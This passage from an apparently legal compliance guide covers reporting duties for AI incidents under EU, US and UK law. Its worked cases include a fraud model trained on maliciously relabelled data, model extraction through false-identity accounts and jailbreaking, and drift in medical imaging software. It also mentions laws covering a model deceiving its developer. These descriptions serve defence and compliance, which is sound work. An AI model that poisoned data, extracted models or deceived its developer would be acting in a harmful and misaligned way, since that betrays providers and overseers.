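*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. This reading is more workable because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed, and until they apply, a provider has no settled legal basis for calling its system high-risk. But a central bank's web page can't settle the question for every EU country, so a provider with a serious incident before December 2027 should ask its national authority.

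Many older systems will remain outside the act even after those dates. The Omnibus applies the act to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company, or a group of related companies, develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

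### How Article 73 treats drift and attacks

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "significant drops in accuracy" and misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It doesn't distinguish between drops caused by an attacker and drops caused by drift. A drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the serious harms.

The AI system can cause the harm indirectly. One example in the draft is a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The Commission would leave out harm that results from wrong and unexpected use. It would count a breach of fundamental rights law only if the breach significantly interfered with people's rights on a large scale, and disruption of critical infrastructure only if it was irreversible. Its examples of irreversible damage include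 permanent loss or corruption of essential records, such as patient data.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the current legal text, requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The provider doesn't have to know why the system failed, and it can send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

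Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft interprets this broadly, and mentions software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data. A provider that responded to an accuracy drop by retraining the live model before informing the authorities could therefore break the rule. It can still run replay comparisons and removal tests on copies. If people are in danger, it should inform the authority and restore the earlier model on the same day, keeping a copy of the model it takes out of service.

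Organisations that use someone else's system, which the act calls deployers, have to tell the provider immediately. Under the draft, this means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's reporting duties.

The guidance is still a draft. The act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only opened a consultation on the draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still described it as a draft after the Omnibus.

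### Rules for the most powerful models

The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into days for companies that have signed it:

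| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code then calls for updates at least every four weeks while the incident is open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

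California's SB 53 uses a narrower definition in one respect. It treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intruder could therefore steal the weights without triggering that part of the law, although the same theft would fall under the EU Code's five-day deadline. SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline.

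### The unfinished US rule

CIRCIA will be the broadest of the US reporting duties. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024, and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that they could cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule, which went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October. CIRCIA's deadlines apply only once the final rule takes effect.

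The final rule may differ from the proposal. CISA (2026) held extra public meetings to hear suggestions for refining the rule's scope and burden. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements. Under the proposal, a company that has already reported to another federal agency may not need to report again, but only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

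Companies can prepare now for one part of the 2024 proposal, which would require them to keep data about a reported incident for at least two years. Many keep AI logs for only 30 or 180 days.

### Case one: a bank's poisoned fraud model

Suppose a bank in the EU learns that someone used a contractor's access key to relabel 400 fraudulent purchases as genuine. The bank trained its fraud model on those labels, and the model has since approved purchases it should have stopped.

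DORA is the most urgent law for the bank. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it includes a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss, or if it passes two of several thresholds, such as costs and losses above €100,000 and an effect on more than 10% of the service's customers. Fraud screening supports card payments, so the bank should assume it is critical unless the bank has classified it otherwise. DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for banks.

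The GDPR may also apply. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration, so changing a label on an identifiable person's purchase can be a breach even if nobody copied the data. The bank then has to judge the risk to cardholders, who may lose money or have legitimate purchases refused.

The AI Act's duty to report incidents probably doesn't apply, whenever it takes effect, because Annex III classes credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank's shares are listed in the US, the bank also has to decide whether the incident is material to investors.

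If the criminal ring had poisoned the bank's model through ordinary purchases, the case for reporting would be weaker. The ring would not have broken into anything, so the bank would have to decide whether the incident had compromised the security of its systems. It could still voluntarily warn its supervisor, since DORA allows this for significant cyber threats. The bank might also have to report the accounts under anti-money-laundering law, which has separate rules and a different recipient.

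### Case two: extraction from a model provider

Legislators wrote many reporting rules with network intrusion in mind, but someone can copy a model without breaking into anything. CIRCIA, for example, covers an incident only if it is substantial and jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

If a customer pays under its own name and trains a competing model on the provider's answers, the provider has a claim for breach of contract but probably no security incident to report.

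False identities make the question harder. The provider can argue that it would never have opened the accounts if it had known who was behind them, so the access lacked authority. A court might disagree, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to look up information does not break the main federal hacking law just by doing so for a forbidden purpose. The case is only a guide, since it concerned a different law with different wording.

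| How the copier gained access | Is it a security breach? | Probable reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| A paid account under its own name | Probably not | Usually none |
| Paid accounts under false identities | Disputed | Usually none, though a listed provider may need to inform investors |
| A customer's stolen access key | Yes | Possible duties for the provider and the customer, especially if the key also gave access to personal data |
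| A break-in to copy the weight files | Yes | Several laws may apply, including the EU Code's five-day deadline |

The EU Code's deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" could arguably cover a large extraction campaign run through false accounts. But the Code's main example of such a breach is theft of the model's weights, and someone who collects answers never obtains the weights. A provider that has signed the Code should ask the AI Office how to interpret the term before it has a case to report.

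If a relay like the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot sends customers' personal data to another company without permission, the company that runs the relay may have to notify a data protection authority, even if the company that owns the model has no duty to.

### Case three: drift that injures patients

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads chest X-rays and estimates which patients can safely wait. In October, a new clinic starts sending the hospital much older patients, and the software is less accurate for them. It rates two seriously ill patients as low risk. Their treatment starts late, and both need intensive care.

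The manufacturer probably has to report the incident even though nobody attacked the software. The software is a medical device, and the EU Medical Device Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. The harm was serious and unexpected, so the deadline is ten days after the manufacturer becomes aware of it. If the manufacturer isn't sure whether an incident is reportable, the regulation still requires it to report by the deadline.

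In the US, the manufacturer would normally have 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration. The hospital would have ten working days to report the serious injuries to the manufacturer.

The AI Act adds little here. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law. It might apply if the software repeatedly failed patients of one ethnic background, but not simply because it misread two X-rays. The GDPR probably doesn't apply either, since nobody breached the security of the patients' data.

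If the investigator later discovers that someone poisoned the training data, the manufacturer should include this in a follow-up report, and cybersecurity duties may begin. The manufacturer shouldn't wait for that finding to report the injuries, because the deadline doesn't depend on it.

### When the clock starts

Most deadlines start before the cause is known, but the starting point varies by law. Suppose an engineer at the bank finds the altered labels at 10:00 on Tuesday 8 December.

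| Rule | What starts the clock | The bank's progress | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Awareness, then classification as major | It classifies the incident at 15:00 on Tuesday | 19:00 on Tuesday |
| GDPR | Reasonable certainty that a security breach affected personal data | The security team confirms this at 16:00 on Tuesday | 16:00 on Friday 11 December |
| SEC rule | A decision that the incident is material | Senior managers decide this on Thursday 10 December | Wednesday 16 December |

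The bank can't postpone its reporting deadlines by delaying decisions about the incident. Under DORA, the first notice is normally due within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of the incident, even if classification is slow. The SEC requires companies to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay. Under the GDPR, the bank can take a short time to investigate whether a breach took place, but a week of testing to find out who was responsible would be hard to defend.

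A drift alert alone doesn't normally start any of these reporting deadlines, because it shows only that something changed, and most of the laws require a harm or a security breach. The incident record should therefore state who first saw evidence of either, and when. If the model team found the altered labels on Tuesday but told the legal staff on Friday, an authority may still count from Tuesday. This is another reason to let any engineer call the security team without a manager's approval.

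### Writing the first notice

The first notice should give the authority enough information to act without committing the organisation to a theory. NIS2 asks in its 24-hour warning whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, so a suspicion is enough at that stage. The bank's notice might read:

*Known: On 7 November, an import job using a contractor's key changed 400 labels from fraud to genuine. A fraud model trained on these labels went live on 1 December. Customers have since reported about €60,000 in fraud that the model approved.*

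*Suspected: Unauthorised use of the key. We have not ruled out a misread instruction.*

*Unknown: Who used the key, and whether other records changed.*

*Action taken: We copied the evidence, disabled the key at 11:30 on 8 December and restored the October model.*

*Next update: Within 72 hours, or sooner if we find further harm.*

The notice describes the altered labels and lists intent under "Suspected". It avoids the word "poisoning" because that would assert that someone altered the data on purpose. Each statement under "Known" should be supported by a record, and estimates should include a range or the word "about". If a later test contradicts the notice, the organisation should correct it openly and explain what changed.

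One person should keep a single list of facts for use in all the notices. The supervisor, the data protection authority and investors need different details, but conflicting dates or loss figures would damage the bank's credibility with all of them. Authorities differ in how they treat confidential material, so legal staff should check each notice for personal data, customer names and details that would help an attacker.

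Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to include legal counsel when they assess an incident, so that the assessment is part of a privileged internal investigation. Opponents in a lawsuit generally can't obtain privileged material. However, privilege protects legal advice better than the underlying facts, so engineers should write their logs and test results accurately and assume that a court may read them.

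### Voluntary channels

An organisation with no duty to report can still share what it knows, which is particularly useful when an extraction campaign involves several providers.

| Channel | What it offers | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Analysis, warnings to other organisations and coordination between agencies | The affected system, the method, a timeline and technical indicators |
| FBI | A criminal investigation, with legal powers to obtain records from other companies | Account, payment and network records, losses and the chain of custody |
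| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Technical advice, and direct help in the most serious cases | The effect on services, indicators and the help required |
| Sector sharing centres, such as FS-ISAC for finance | Warnings from similar companies | Patterns that another company could search for |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised incident data for contributors | How the attack worked, without names |
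| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential exchange between member AI developers | Prompt templates, access methods and signs that accounts are linked |

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), written for AI providers, developers and adopters, includes checklists of the information to send about an incident or weakness. Senders can mark how widely recipients may share it using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that many security teams use. For instance, red restricts information to the named recipients, while green allows sharing within the wider security community.

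The FBI is the better choice if the company wants someone prosecuted. The payments company can see that 40 accounts share a card, but it can't force the bank that issued the card to reveal who owns the card, whereas investigators can apply for a court order. But the company loses some control over timing and may have to keep evidence for years.

The NCSC is not a regulator. It has agreed with the UK's data protection authority not to pass on details of an incident without the affected organisation's consent. Telling the NCSC therefore doesn't replace notifying the data protection authority.

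MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme for sharing anonymised incident reports alongside ATLAS, its public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. An anonymised report may help another investigator recognise the method, but it won't help catch the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum is more useful during an ongoing extraction campaign. Its member companies agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, though smaller developers outside the forum don't receive it.

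### The April 2026 memorandum

The US government has also promised to share information about extraction. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The memorandum accuses foreign organisations, mainly in China, of copying US models on an industrial scale through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards).

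The Next Web reports that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with US AI companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the government also promises to promote wider sharing between developers and to help them detect unauthorised extraction. Government intelligence could help a provider because agencies may know who operates a proxy network when the provider can see only the network's accounts. Advisory AA26-251A followed in September.

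The memorandum instructs agencies and doesn't set a reporting deadline for companies. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the US policy institute IAPS, argues that the memorandum needs specific mechanisms for holding attackers accountable and further policy on their access to advanced chips. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a bill that would go further, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a US House committee advanced the day before the memorandum. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

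This means a mistaken report could do more harm. If a provider names the wrong company to another provider, that company may lose an account. If the same claim contributed to a government list, the company could lose access to US customers. The provider should therefore keep its evidence of coordination separate from its evidence about who directed the campaign, and say how confident it is in each.

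### Legal and privacy risks of sharing

Query monitors raise many false alarms, so a list of suspect accounts usually includes innocent customers. If the payments company reported every flagged client to a sharing centre, other companies might refuse to serve honest shops, and the shops would not know why. The company should share only cases with further evidence, such as linked accounts under conflicting identities, and tell recipients when it clears a client it reported.

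Technical patterns are safer to share than identities. The exact wording of a prompt template can help another provider search its logs without revealing anyone's name. Payment details need more care because an ordinary hash gives card numbers, like other short inputs, little protection. Companies that want to compare cards can use a keyed hash, so that outsiders can't check guessed numbers without the secret key. A written agreement can set out who holds the key and when everyone deletes the data.

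In Europe, the company also needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but the company must still limit the data to what is necessary. Prompts are especially risky to share because customers may have typed medical details, passwords or business secrets into them.

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" and follow its privacy rules. Those protections lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then renewed them only for a short period, so lawyers should check that they are in force before the company shares anything. It is also unclear whether a paying customer's query pattern counts as a threat indicator. The same difficulty keeps some model extraction out of the reporting laws.

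Competitors that exchange information also risk breaching competition law. They should share only attack methods and evidence, leave out prices and sales plans, and each decide on their own whether to ban an account. The incident lead should check the timing of any warning, because one shared too widely may reach the attacker before the company has blocked the remaining accounts.
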